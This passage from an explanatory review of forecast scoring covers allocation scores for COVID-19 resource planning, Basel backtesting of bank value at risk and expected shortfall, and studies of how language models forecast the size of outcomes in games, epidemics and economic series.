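| 1,500 | 5% | 300 and 1,200 | 700 and 800 | 25 | 54 |

With a stock of up to 1,000 beds, the planner never has enough to send South more than 800, so the forecast probabilities above 800 don't affect the allocation. With 1,500, a planner using the capped forecast sends 400 extra beds to North, where they will almost certainly stand empty, and expected unmet need more than doubles. Whatever the stock, South's expected CRPS is 1.8% worse with the capped forecast, and its threshold-weighted CRPS above 800 beds is 7% worse. The allocation score can therefore be far more sensitive to a tail error than either of these scores, or completely insensitive to it, depending on how many beds are available.

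### The Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tried the score on 14-day-ahead forecasts of daily COVID-19 admissions in the 50 US states and Washington DC. They used the Forecast Hub's weekly rounds from 22 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, which covered the first Omicron wave. They imagined a planner with a national stock of 15,000 units of an unspecified resource, where each new admission needed one unit. This stock was too small at the peak of the wave but more than enough before and after it.

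They also scored an allocation proportional to each state's population, which needs no forecast. The table shows results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and averages over the 13 weeks for which nine of the models had complete forecasts. Lower is better on both scores.

| Forecast | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13-week average | WIS, 13-week average |
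|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Split by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
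| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 | – | – |

On 3 January the two scores ranked some models very differently. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of the ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Its intervals were wide and often contained the outcome, but an allocation based on its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score although its forecasts were generally too low. Underestimating need in most states does little harm to the allocation, just as overestimating it did little harm when the forecast for North and South was doubled.

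When the scores were averaged over the 13 weeks, the two rankings mostly agreed. Their rank correlation was about 0.83, compared with about 0.33 on 3 January, and the same four models took the top four places in both. The abstract's statement that the rankings "can vary substantially" is therefore fair for a single week but too strong for the whole wave.

The allocation score also shows how much the forecasts would have helped the planner, which is hard to tell from a WIS of 70 or 87. Allocating by the best ensemble left 75 fewer needs unmet per day than splitting the stock by population, a difference equal to 0.5% of the stock. No other ensemble and no individual model beat the population split. Thirteen Mondays from one wave are too few to rank forecasts this close, but they give little reason to think that most of the models would have helped this planner.

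### Uncertainty about the stock

The choice of a stock of 15,000 also determined how much weight each week received. Scores were highest in late December, when national admissions rose past that level, and in late January, when admissions fell back below it. On the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, every model scored below 500 and the average was below 100.

When the stock is unknown, Gerding and colleagues average the score over possible values, with a weight p(K) on each:

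integrated score = ∫ S(F, y; K) p(K) dK.

This average is still proper. They calculated it for 3 January in two ways. One put most of the weight near 15,000, using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the other gave equal weight to every stock from 200 to 60,000. They describe the ranking as fairly stable across stocks. CU-select came first and UVA-Ensemble last both times, but USC-SI_kJalpha, which ranked third of the ten models with a stock of 15,000, ranked seventh under equal weights.

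Some of that fall may come from the evaluation itself. Only 19,581 patients were admitted that day, so a planner with 60,000 units would be relying on the far tails of most forecasts. The models supplied no quantiles above 99%, so Gerding and colleagues joined the 23 quantiles with a smooth curve and added normal tails.

This reconstruction makes the score improper when an analyst applies it after the fact. A forecaster who believes in a heavy tail may submit honest quantiles, but the normal tail fitted to them can imply a different split from the one the forecaster would choose. The paper reports small discrepancies within the range of the quantiles and warns that they could be severe outside it.

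Announcing the method in advance restores propriety, but a forecaster could then enter the desired allocations as the medians. This would earn the right allocation score but make the medians useless to everyone else. Gerding and colleagues prefer that a forecasting hub ask for the allocations themselves, at several stock levels, alongside the usual quantiles. The hub would then collect separate answers for forecasting and allocation, even though one number can in principle serve as both a proper score and a measure of the decision.

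### The ideal planner

The planner in the model trusts the forecast completely and treats every unmet need as equally bad. Real officials may care more about a state with a vulnerable population, or refuse to leave any state with nothing. They can also move supplies again the following week, but the model allows only one decision. Gerding and colleagues exclude vaccines and anything else that would change the number of people who fall ill, because the outcome would then depend on the allocation. Hospital admissions are only a rough guide to the need for ventilators, since many patients never require one.

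A government programme in Sierra Leone offers some evidence that officials will follow such a planner. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a fixed stock of free medicines among health facilities to minimise expected unmet demand, the same loss as in the allocation score. The system trains its forecasts for the same purpose, giving more weight to facilities likely to run short. The government first used it in 5 of the country's 16 districts in 2023. Officials could override the system, but the overlap between its allocations and theirs ranged from 0.89 to 1. Consumption of the medicines rose by an estimated 19% in those districts, and the government then extended it nationwide.

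The 19% figure compares the whole system with the earlier spreadsheet-based method, so it doesn't show how much the choice of loss contributed. The programme also showed that allocation scoring can be hard to apply in practice. Clinics record the patients who receive a medicine but not those they turn away, so Chung and colleagues had to measure consumption instead of unmet demand. Hospital admissions could understate need in the same way when beds run out, especially where the shortage is worst.

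### Evaluations since 2024

Routine evaluations still mostly use the WIS. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* uses it for US flu admissions from 2022 to 2025. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* divides admissions by population first, so that regional and national scores are on the same scale. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) also uses the WIS, with the same 11 intervals as the Forecast Hub.

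Researchers who want a measure closer to decisions have mostly studied decisions other than allocation. Bilinski (2025), in *Sunny with a Chance of Hurricane*, mentions the allocation score as a recent innovation but applies simpler tests to the Forecast Hub's forecasts, such as whether they correctly predicted a continuous rise in cases or admissions. These predictions were right roughly 60–80% of the time. Bilinski acknowledges that such measures are not strictly proper. Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025), in *From metric to action*, compared how valuable COVID-19 case forecasts were to different decision-makers and found that ensembles were often, but not always, the most valuable.

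Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, argue that the decision in seasonal flu is whether to prepare for a severe season at all, rather than how to divide scarce supplies. They apply relative economic value to US forecasts of the seasonal peak. Of the models considered, CU-BMA had the highest average value, 0.47, but ranked second to last on a logarithmic score. The model that ranked first on that score had an average value of −0.10, so acting on the long-run frequency of severe seasons would have cost less than acting on its forecasts.

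That reversal is based on seven seasons, only one of which was severe. CU-BMA put the probability of a severe season at 54.5% for that one and below 10% for most of the others. Gerlee and colleagues also had no estimate of the cost-loss ratio, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 0.95 with equal weight. This gives most of the weight to health officials who would prepare only if a severe season were quite likely.

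## Bank losses and the counting of bad days

Unlike a flu forecaster with a poor score, a bank with a poor forecasting record faces a penalty that its supervisor applies largely by rule. A bank that uses its own model to forecast trading losses must hold more capital, the money that absorbs losses, if its losses exceed the forecasts on too many days. A mistaken count of those days therefore has a direct financial cost.

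### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk, or VaR, is a loss that a bank should exceed only with a small fixed probability. If the 99% VaR for tomorrow is 10 million, there is a 1% chance of losing more than that. Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss in the worst cases, which at level ν means the worst 1 − ν of the distribution:

ES_ν = (1/(1 − ν)) ∫ VaR_α dα, taken from α = ν to 1.

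Suppose a trading book loses nothing on 96% of days, 10 million on 3% and 40 million on 1%. The 99% VaR is 10 million, because larger losses come on only 1% of days. The worst 2.5% of days are the 1% with a loss of 40 million and another 1.5% with a loss of 10 million, so the 97.5% ES is

(1 × 40 + 1.5 × 10)/2.5 = 22 million.

If the largest loss were 400 million instead of 40 million, the VaR would still be 10 million, but the ES would be 166 million. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes this sensitivity to the severity of losses as an advantage of ES over VaR.

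The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, now bases capital for trading risk on ES, usually at the 97.5% level. For normally distributed losses, this is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 versus 2.33 standard deviations). But the test that determines the penalty still uses VaR.

### The Basel backtest

A backtest compares past forecasts with what happened. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its loss on each of the last 250 trading days with its one-day 99% VaR for that day. A day counts as an exception if the loss was larger than the VaR or if the bank can't produce the figures. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual profits and losses and once using hypothetical ones, which assume that it kept the previous evening's positions all day. The higher count determines the multiplier on the capital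 requirement from the bank's model.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over green zone | Increase needed if losses are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% | 33% |

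In the red zone, the supervisor may also stop the bank from using the model. The Basel Committee set 1 January 2023 as the start date for these rules, but national regulators adopt them on their own timetables.

The last column follows the reasoning in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's "99%" VaR really covers only 98% of days. For normal losses, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so multiplying the VaR by 1.13 corrects the error. The Committee says that concern about heavier tails also influenced the multipliers, yet they are almost exactly what normal losses would require. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the multiplier would have to be 1.25.

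Individual trading desks face a separate test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

### How often the count is wrong

If the VaR forecasts are right, each day independently has a 1% chance of an exception, so the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. The next table uses the probabilities that the Committee's guidance gives for correct and incorrect models.

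| True coverage of the "99%" VaR | Average exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model therefore has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, and a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off makes both errors unlikely. Trading desks have a much looser limit of 12 exceptions. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR five times as often as they should has a 52% chance of staying within that limit.

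More data would help. With 1,000 days, the Committee's method would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions. A correct model would reach that zone about 8% of the time, and a model with 98% coverage would stay below it only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, and the bank may change both its model and its business in that time.

The weak test also gives banks an incentive to understate risk. Suppose losses are normal and a bank scales all its loss forecasts down by 12%, which reduces its coverage to 98%. Its average multiplier rises 9%, from 1.53 to 1.66, but its capital requirement is still nearly 4% lower than with a correct model. This calculation leaves out the supervisor's power to question or reject the model. The multipliers alone are not a proper penalty, because a bank that wants to hold less capital does better by reporting less risk than it expects.

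### What the count leaves out

The count does not measure the size of losses beyond the VaR. In the trading-book example, the chance of each number of exceptions is the same whether the worst loss is 40 million or 400 million.

It also ignores when exceptions happen. Suppose 50 of the 250 days are turbulent, each with a 4.6% chance of a 40 million loss, and the other 200 are calm, each with a 0.1% chance. A bank that reports a VaR of 10 million every day still averages 2.5 exceptions. Like forecaster B in the flood example, its forecasts are right on average but don't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Its large losses also come close together, which leaves it little time to recover between them.

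Statisticians can test for such clustering. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, describe a general method that multiplies each day's error (the exception indicator minus 1%) by something the bank knew beforehand, such as whether the previous day had an exception. The products average zero if the forecasts make full use of that information. The method is hard to apply to rare events. When Nolde and Ziegel included earlier days' errors in a 5,000-day simulation, the two-sided test at the 99% level rejected every model, even the one that generated the data.

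The bank can also pass by being too cautious. If it reports a VaR of 40 million every day, it never has an exception. Nolde and Ziegel note that supervisors accept this because they don't object to a bank holding extra capital. But this makes a clean record poor evidence of an accurate model, which matters to the bank's managers if they use the VaR to decide how much risk to take.

### Scores for risk measures

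A score can penalise both overstating and understating risk. Statisticians call a risk measure elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest only when the reported number is the true one.

VaR is elicitable. If r is the reported 99% VaR and x the loss, one suitable score is

S(r, x) = 0.01r + max(0, x − r).

Each extra unit of r adds a penalty of 0.01, so, as in the hospital's choice of how many beds to buy, raising r is worthwhile until the chance of a loss larger than r falls to 1%, which happens when r equals the 99% VaR. This score is the quantile score described earlier for inflation forecasts, apart from a factor of 2 and a term that the forecaster can't affect.

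Nolde and Ziegel used this score in a simulation of returns with changing volatility. A forecaster called the "magician" knew the true model, and each "historian" forecast the 99% quantile of the last 250, 500 or 1,000 returns.

| Forecaster | Exceptions over 5,000 days | Score over 5,000 days | Exceptions over 95,000 days | Score over 95,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magician | 1.08% | 0.0275 | 1.04% | 0.0309 |
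| Historian, 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 | 1.57% | 0.0427 |
| Historian, 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 | 1.34% | 0.0428 |
| Historian, 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 | 1.16% | 0.0429 |

Over 5,000 days, or about twenty years, the 1,000-day historian's exception rate is closer to 1% than the magician's. An evaluator who ranked the forecasters by this rate would wrongly place the historian above the magician, who has the best score over both periods.

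ES is not elicitable, meaning that no score always gives the true ES the lowest expected penalty. Suppose one portfolio always loses 10 million, and another loses 20 million with probability 1.25% and nothing otherwise. Both have a 97.5% ES of 10 million, so if such a score existed, 10 million would be the best report for either one. It would also be the best report for someone who holds one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, because the expected penalty would be the average of the expected penalties for the two portfolios. But the true ES for that person is 12.5 million. Brehmer and Strokorb's proof that no score works for the tail index alone uses mixtures in a similar way.

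The outcome for ES is better than for the tail index, because one additional number is enough. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and ES at the same level are jointly elicitable under mild conditions. Nolde and Ziegel recommend a score that, for reports v and e of the 97.5% VaR and ES, is equivalent to

S(v, e, x) = [v + 40 max(0, x − v)]/e + log e − 1,

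where e must be positive and 40 is 1/0.025. The expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and its lowest value is the true ES. With v correct, the expected score is therefore ES/e + log e − 1, which is lowest when e equals the true ES.

In the trading-book example, the 97.5% VaR is also 10 million. The table compares the correct report with two others.

| Reported VaR and ES, in millions | Average exceptions in 250 days | Expected score |
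|---|---|---|
| 10 and 22 (correct) | 2.5 | 3.09 |
| 10 and 11 (ES too low) | 2.5 | 3.40 |
| 40 and 40 (too cautious) | 0 | 3.69 |

The count ranks the first two reports equally and the third best, while the score ranks the correct report first. But a year may be too short for the score to identify the correct report reliably. On a day without a 40-million loss, the report with the low ES scores 2.31, which is better than the correct report's 2.55. The low report scores worse over the year only if there are at least two such losses, so it has about a 29% chance of scoring better than the correct one.

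### Comparing a bank's model with a standard one

A supervisor could use scores to test whether a bank's model is better than an alternative. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, propose comparing it with a standard model by applying the Diebold–Mariano test to the difference in scores. The bank's model is in the green zone if it is significantly better than the standard model, the red zone if it is significantly worse, and the yellow zone if the difference is not significant.

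If only a green result counts as a pass, the burden of proof moves to the bank. Under the present system, a model passes unless the evidence against it is strong, so a lack of evidence helps the bank. Fissler and colleagues compare their stricter version to drug regulation, where a company must show that a new medicine works.

They tested the idea on 10,000 simulated periods of 250 days. Each day's return had variance 1 and a mean drawn from a standard normal distribution. An informed model used each day's mean, and an uninformed model used the same overall distribution every day. When the bank used the informed model, the Basel count put it in the green zone in 89% of periods, and the comparative tests did so in 87–88%. When the bank used the uninformed model, its exceptions still occurred independently on 1% of days, so it passed the Basel count just as often. The comparative tests, with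 the two models swapped, put it in the red zone in 87–88% of periods.

Comparing models would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where one model accounted for half the variation in returns and the other for none. Rival models at a real bank would differ much less. Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings in their own simulation became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days. With 250 days, many comparisons would probably end in the yellow zone, and a rule that passed only green models would then reject good models along with bad ones.

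Nolde and Ziegel recommend keeping the pass-or-fail test and adding a comparison of the models that pass it. They tried both on six forecasting methods, using 10,920 days of the NASDAQ Composite index up to May 2016. All six methods allowed for changing volatility, with shocks assumed to be either normal or skewed and heavy-tailed. Each method estimated the tail from the assumed distribution, from past shocks or from an extreme-value curve fitted to the largest shocks.

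| Shocks | Tail estimate | Average 97.5% ES forecast | Calibration test, p-value | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Assumed distribution | 2.375% | 0.000 | 1.0492 |
| Normal | Past shocks | 2.777% | 0.022 | 0.9637 |
| Normal | Extreme-value curve | 2.813% | 0.261 | 0.9607 |
| Skewed | Assumed distribution | 2.810% | 0.001 | 0.9691 |
| Skewed | Past shocks | 2.816% | 0.139 | 0.9617 |
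| Skewed | Extreme-value curve | 2.857% | 0.327 | 0.9597 |

The three methods that passed the calibration test at the 5% level also had the three best scores. The second and fourth methods failed the test even though their average forecasts were within 3% of those from the methods that passed, which shows why both the test and the scores are useful. A stricter calibration test also rejected the normal model with the extreme-value curve, even though it had the second-best score. Nolde and Ziegel describe this disagreement as puzzling. A supervisor also can't tell from a poor joint score whether the VaR, the ES or both were wrong.

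### Why supervisors still count

In its guidance, the Basel Committee says it chose a one-day VaR because a bank changes its positions so much over a longer period that its results no longer test the original forecast. Fee income and trades made during the day can distort even one-day results, so the Committee requires the hypothetical count alongside the actual one.

Counting also needs very few assumptions. Nolde and Ziegel note that exceptions from correct one-day forecasts follow the binomial distribution almost regardless of how losses behave, so a supervisor can calculate the error rates in advance. A comparative test relies on a large-sample approximation, which very large losses can make inaccurate. For a comparative test, the supervisor would also have to choose and maintain a standard model and pick one of many valid scores, and different scores sometimes rank imperfect models differently.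 The standard formula for desks that fail their backtests can't serve as the standard model, because it doesn't produce forecasts of VaR or ES.

These are good reasons to keep a count as an alarm, but they don't make it a good measure of a model's quality. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) cites Gross and colleagues, who similarly regard the Basel test as more a check for excessive exceptions than a backtest.

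A supervisor can learn more by counting bad days at several VaR levels. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses these counts to test ES indirectly, since ES is approximately an average of VaRs at levels further into the tail. The Committee's limits for trading desks already use two levels, but they are so loose that they detect only very large errors. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2017) extends the three coloured zones to ES itself.

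### Newer tests of tail losses

An annual count makes a supervisor wait for the end of a fixed period. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) extends a method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that accumulates evidence every day, like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the bank's forecasts. For reports v and e of the 97.5% VaR and ES, each unit of the bet returns

40 max(0, x − v)/(e − v).

If both reports are right, the average return is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A gambler who starts with 1 then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A supervisor can therefore check every day and act as soon as the total reaches 20, without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

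Suppose the gambler bets 1% of the total on the trading book each day, and the book loses 40 million on each of days 100 and 200. If the bank reported an ES of 11 million, the total after 200 days is 23, enough to reject the forecasts. If it reported the correct 22 million, the total is 0.54. The Basel count is two in both cases, well inside the green zone.

This bet requires a correct VaR as well as an ES. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a VaR forecast, but evidence accumulates more slowly. Its simulations show that the method can detect banks that report too low an ES, though not how it would perform on the records of real banks.

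Other recent work deals with large models and portfolios. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) constructs an ES test whose results change little when there are small errors in estimating the model. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) applies the two-stage approach to VaR, checking two models and then comparing their scores. It finds that the usual normal approximation fails in its setting.

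In *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a more general answer to which tail measures a score can assess. They study measures that apply some ordinary measure only to losses beyond a chosen quantile, as ES applies the mean. If the ordinary measure is elicitable and its score meets an additional condition, the tail measure is elicitable jointly with the quantile. The resulting scores resemble Holzmann and Klar's weighted scores, except that the forecast quantile sets the region of interest. The ordinary measure must be elicitable, and the variance isn't, so a supervisor who wanted to score the variance of the worst losses would need to ask for more than that variance and the quantile.

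## Language models and opposite verdicts on the same forecasts

A count of exceptions shows how often a bank's losses exceed its VaR but not by how much. Most tests of language models as forecasters have a similar gap, because they score the probabilities models give for yes-or-no questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) also asked models how large the outcome would be. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions but worse at forecasting the size of distant outcomes.

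### How the models made their forecasts

The first set of questions came from FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players played each game. The researchers stopped it at a chosen turn and wrote a report on its state, which language models used to forecast later turns. The games were new, so no model could have seen the results in training. A yes-or-no question might be whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60, and the matching continuous question was how much they would have. Other questions covered territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score.

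For each continuous question, a model gave its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. The researchers joined these with straight lines to make a predictive distribution and calculated its CRPS.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The 29 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 114 to Claude Opus 4.6 at 155, though most comparisons left out one or two. The results are rank correlations between this index and forecast quality, so a positive correlation means more capable models tended to forecast better.

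### The reversal

| FreeCiv forecasts | Score | Rank correlation with capability | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 | 27 |
| Continuous questions, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 | 28 |
| Continuous questions, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 | 28 |
| Continuous questions on money, territory, population and cities | CRPS | −0.51 | 28 |
| The same forecasts, converted to yes-or-no | Brier | +0.50 | 28 |

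The last two rows are the most informative because both come from scoring the same forecasts. The researchers took the probability each predictive distribution gave to the outcome exceeding its median across 55 games, and scored that. A difference between the two kinds of question therefore can't explain the reversal.

The −0.42 estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. Money was the only quantity that showed a clear reversal on its own. The correlation for the other three quantities in the fourth row was −0.26 at the longest horizon, which could be due to chance.

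Merrill and colleagues trace the problem to the upper tail. Money, territory, population and cities often grow quickly and then fall. Money fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. A capable model extrapolates the growth, which raises its 90% quantile and leads to a large penalty when the growth stops. The correlation for the score of that quantile alone went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile changed little.

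To test this explanation, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention slowed transmission. The language models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62, but it was +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, so a drop alone does not cause the reversal. The researchers did not test fast growth that continues, so they haven't shown that a drop is necessary.

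The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries (−0.54), house prices in 19 American cities after 2005 (−0.67) and consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations (−0.59). But the researchers chose these series because the growth had ended, which puts any forecaster who expected it to continue at a disadvantage, a form of the forecaster's dilemma. The measles data are better evidence because the researchers used every combination of American state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, 1,339 in all. The correlation for measles was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty weeks.

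The real series were also unlabelled, unlike the data a health agency would give a model. When the prompt included the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Labels made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices for 1985–89, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

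### Two forecasts with the same probability

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a health department wants to know whether measles cases will pass 1,000 next week. Two forecasts each give an 80% chance of 500 cases. The first puts the other 20% on 2,000 cases, and the second on 20,000.

| Cases that occur | Brier score, both forecasts | CRPS, first forecast | CRPS, second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
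| 500 | 0.04 | 60 | 780 |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 960 | 1,680 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 18,960 | 12,480 |

Both forecasts give a 20% chance of passing 1,000 cases, so they get the same Brier score at that threshold. If the first is right, its expected CRPS is 240, compared with 960 for the second. A department that only has to decide whether to issue an alert at 1,000 cases loses nothing by using the second forecast, but one that stocks enough medicine for that forecast's 90% quantile would buy ten times too much.

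In a week with 500 cases, the CRPS gap of 720 comes entirely from thresholds between 2,000 and 20,000, where the first forecast gives a probability of zero and the second gives 20%:

0.2² × 18,000 = 720.

A Brier score with the threshold at 5,000 would also favour the first forecast in such a week, by 0 to 0.04.

### The threshold and the scale

Merrill and colleagues checked whether a different threshold would remove the disagreement. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, they calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10% to the 90% quantile of the observed outcomes. The correlation with capability was positive at all nine, between +0.28 and +0.57 across the two longest horizons, while the correlation using the CRPS was −0.40. They conclude that the reversal comes from adding up the scores over all thresholds rather than from the choice of any one.

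But the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores at different thresholds, so the poor results must come from some of those thresholds. The most likely ones are above the 90% quantile, which the check didn't cover, although rank correlations don't add up the way scores do. This weakens one of the paper's recommendations, that evaluators could replace the CRPS with Brier scores at several upper-tail thresholds. The correlation was still +0.43 at the 90% quantile, so the thresholds would probably have to include levels that outcomes rarely or never reached.

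The scale matters because an absurdly high forecast is wrong over a wide range of those levels, so a few such forecasts can dominate the average CRPS. If the second forecast in the example put its 20% on 200,000 cases, its Brier score in a 500-case week would still be at most 0.04 at any threshold above 500, but its CRPS would rise from 780 to 7,980.

That seems to have happened with measles. At 16 weeks, outcomes were below the models' 90% quantiles only 21% of the time, so these quantiles were usually too low. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% (correlation +0.54), even though their CRPS was worse. The score for a 90% quantile penalises overshooting by one measles case only a ninth as much as undershooting by one. With overshoots only 21% of the time, the average overshoot would have to be about 34 times the average undershoot to add as much to the total. Merrill and colleagues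 blame the worse scores on raised quantiles in the "more common" seasons with low outcomes, but for measles they seem to have come mainly from a minority of enormous overshoots. Several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best.

An experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 helps to separate typical errors from absurd ones. It compared versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Each version produced ten continuations of each of 100 artificial epidemics. The trimmed mean in the table leaves out the most extreme results at both ends.

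| Llama 3.1 version | Median CRPS at 210 days | Trimmed mean CRPS at 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the largest averages have no practical meaning. But the medians also rose, especially for the larger model after post-training, so a few absurd forecasts can't fully explain the worse scores. For the smaller model, post-training barely changed the median but made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics. On series with straight-line growth, the four versions performed about equally well.

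An evaluator who wants to limit the effect of absurd forecasts could score the logarithm of the number of cases, which keeps the score proper. In the 500-case week, the second forecast's penalty would then be 2.7 times the first's instead of 13 times. The evaluator could also use a threshold-weighted CRPS that gives no weight to case counts above the population. Either method could be used to test how much of the reversal remains when an impossible number is penalized little more than a very bad one.

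### Replaying a simulated world

An early version of the FreeCiv test scored each question against a single continuation of the game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version that replays each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilization collapses in 12 of the replays, the estimated probability of collapse, q, is 1.2%. An evaluator can then compare a forecast f with q without waiting for hundreds of rare events. *ForecastBench-Sim* also uses Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity, whose disasters include earthquakes and nuclear meltdowns, and Starsim, a disease simulator.

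A tail question has q above zero and no higher than 5%. The researchers select these questions by q, before drawing an outcome, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. The score averages over all replays, including the great majority in which the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating.

They score tail questions in "excess bits", which measure how much worse the forecast's expected logarithmic score is than that of q itself:

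excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

If the true probability q is 1%, a forecast f of 10% has an excess log score of 0.103 bits, and a forecast of 0.1% has an excess of 0.020 bits. The excess Brier score, (f − q)², is only 0.000081 for the forecast of 0.1%.

Selecting questions by q and scoring only the tail can reward forecasts that are too low, whereas scoring only disasters rewards forecasts that are too high. The replays start from the complete saved game, while the models see only a report. Suppose two events look equally likely from the report, but one has a q of 1% and the other 19%. An honest forecaster gives both 10%. Only the first is a tail question, so the forecaster appears to exaggerate rare events tenfold and would have scored better by saying 1%.

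This complicates the finding that every model overestimated rare events. In FreeCiv, the models' average forecasts on tail questions were between 13% and 34%, while the average q was 2%. But a baseline that used the frequency of similar events in other games also averaged 17%, so much of the apparent overestimation may come from the selection. The models that gave the lowest forecasts on tail questions also tended to give the lowest on questions with q between 5% and 95%, where every model's forecasts were too low on average. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem in one check by pooling all 3,000 Micropolis questions. More capable models still did better, with a correlation of +0.80 when scored in excess bits.

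| Questions | Correlation with capability, Micropolis | Correlation with capability, FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| q between 5% and 95%, excess Brier score | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| Tail questions, excess bits | +0.75 | +0.34 |
| Continuous questions, excess CRPS | +0.82 | +0.59 |

The continuous results conflict with those of the earlier paper. More capable models now did better in FreeCiv at every horizon, though none beat a simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. The later study changed the models, questions and scoring, so the cause of the conflict is uncertain, but the questions are probably part of it. The new continuous set leaves out money, which had the clearest reversal in the earlier set. Counts of technologies and wonders, which rarely or never fall, make up 82 of the 300 questions and 58% of the total CRPS before the researchers subtract the unavoidable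 part. Technology counts had a positive correlation in the earlier set too, even at the longest horizon.

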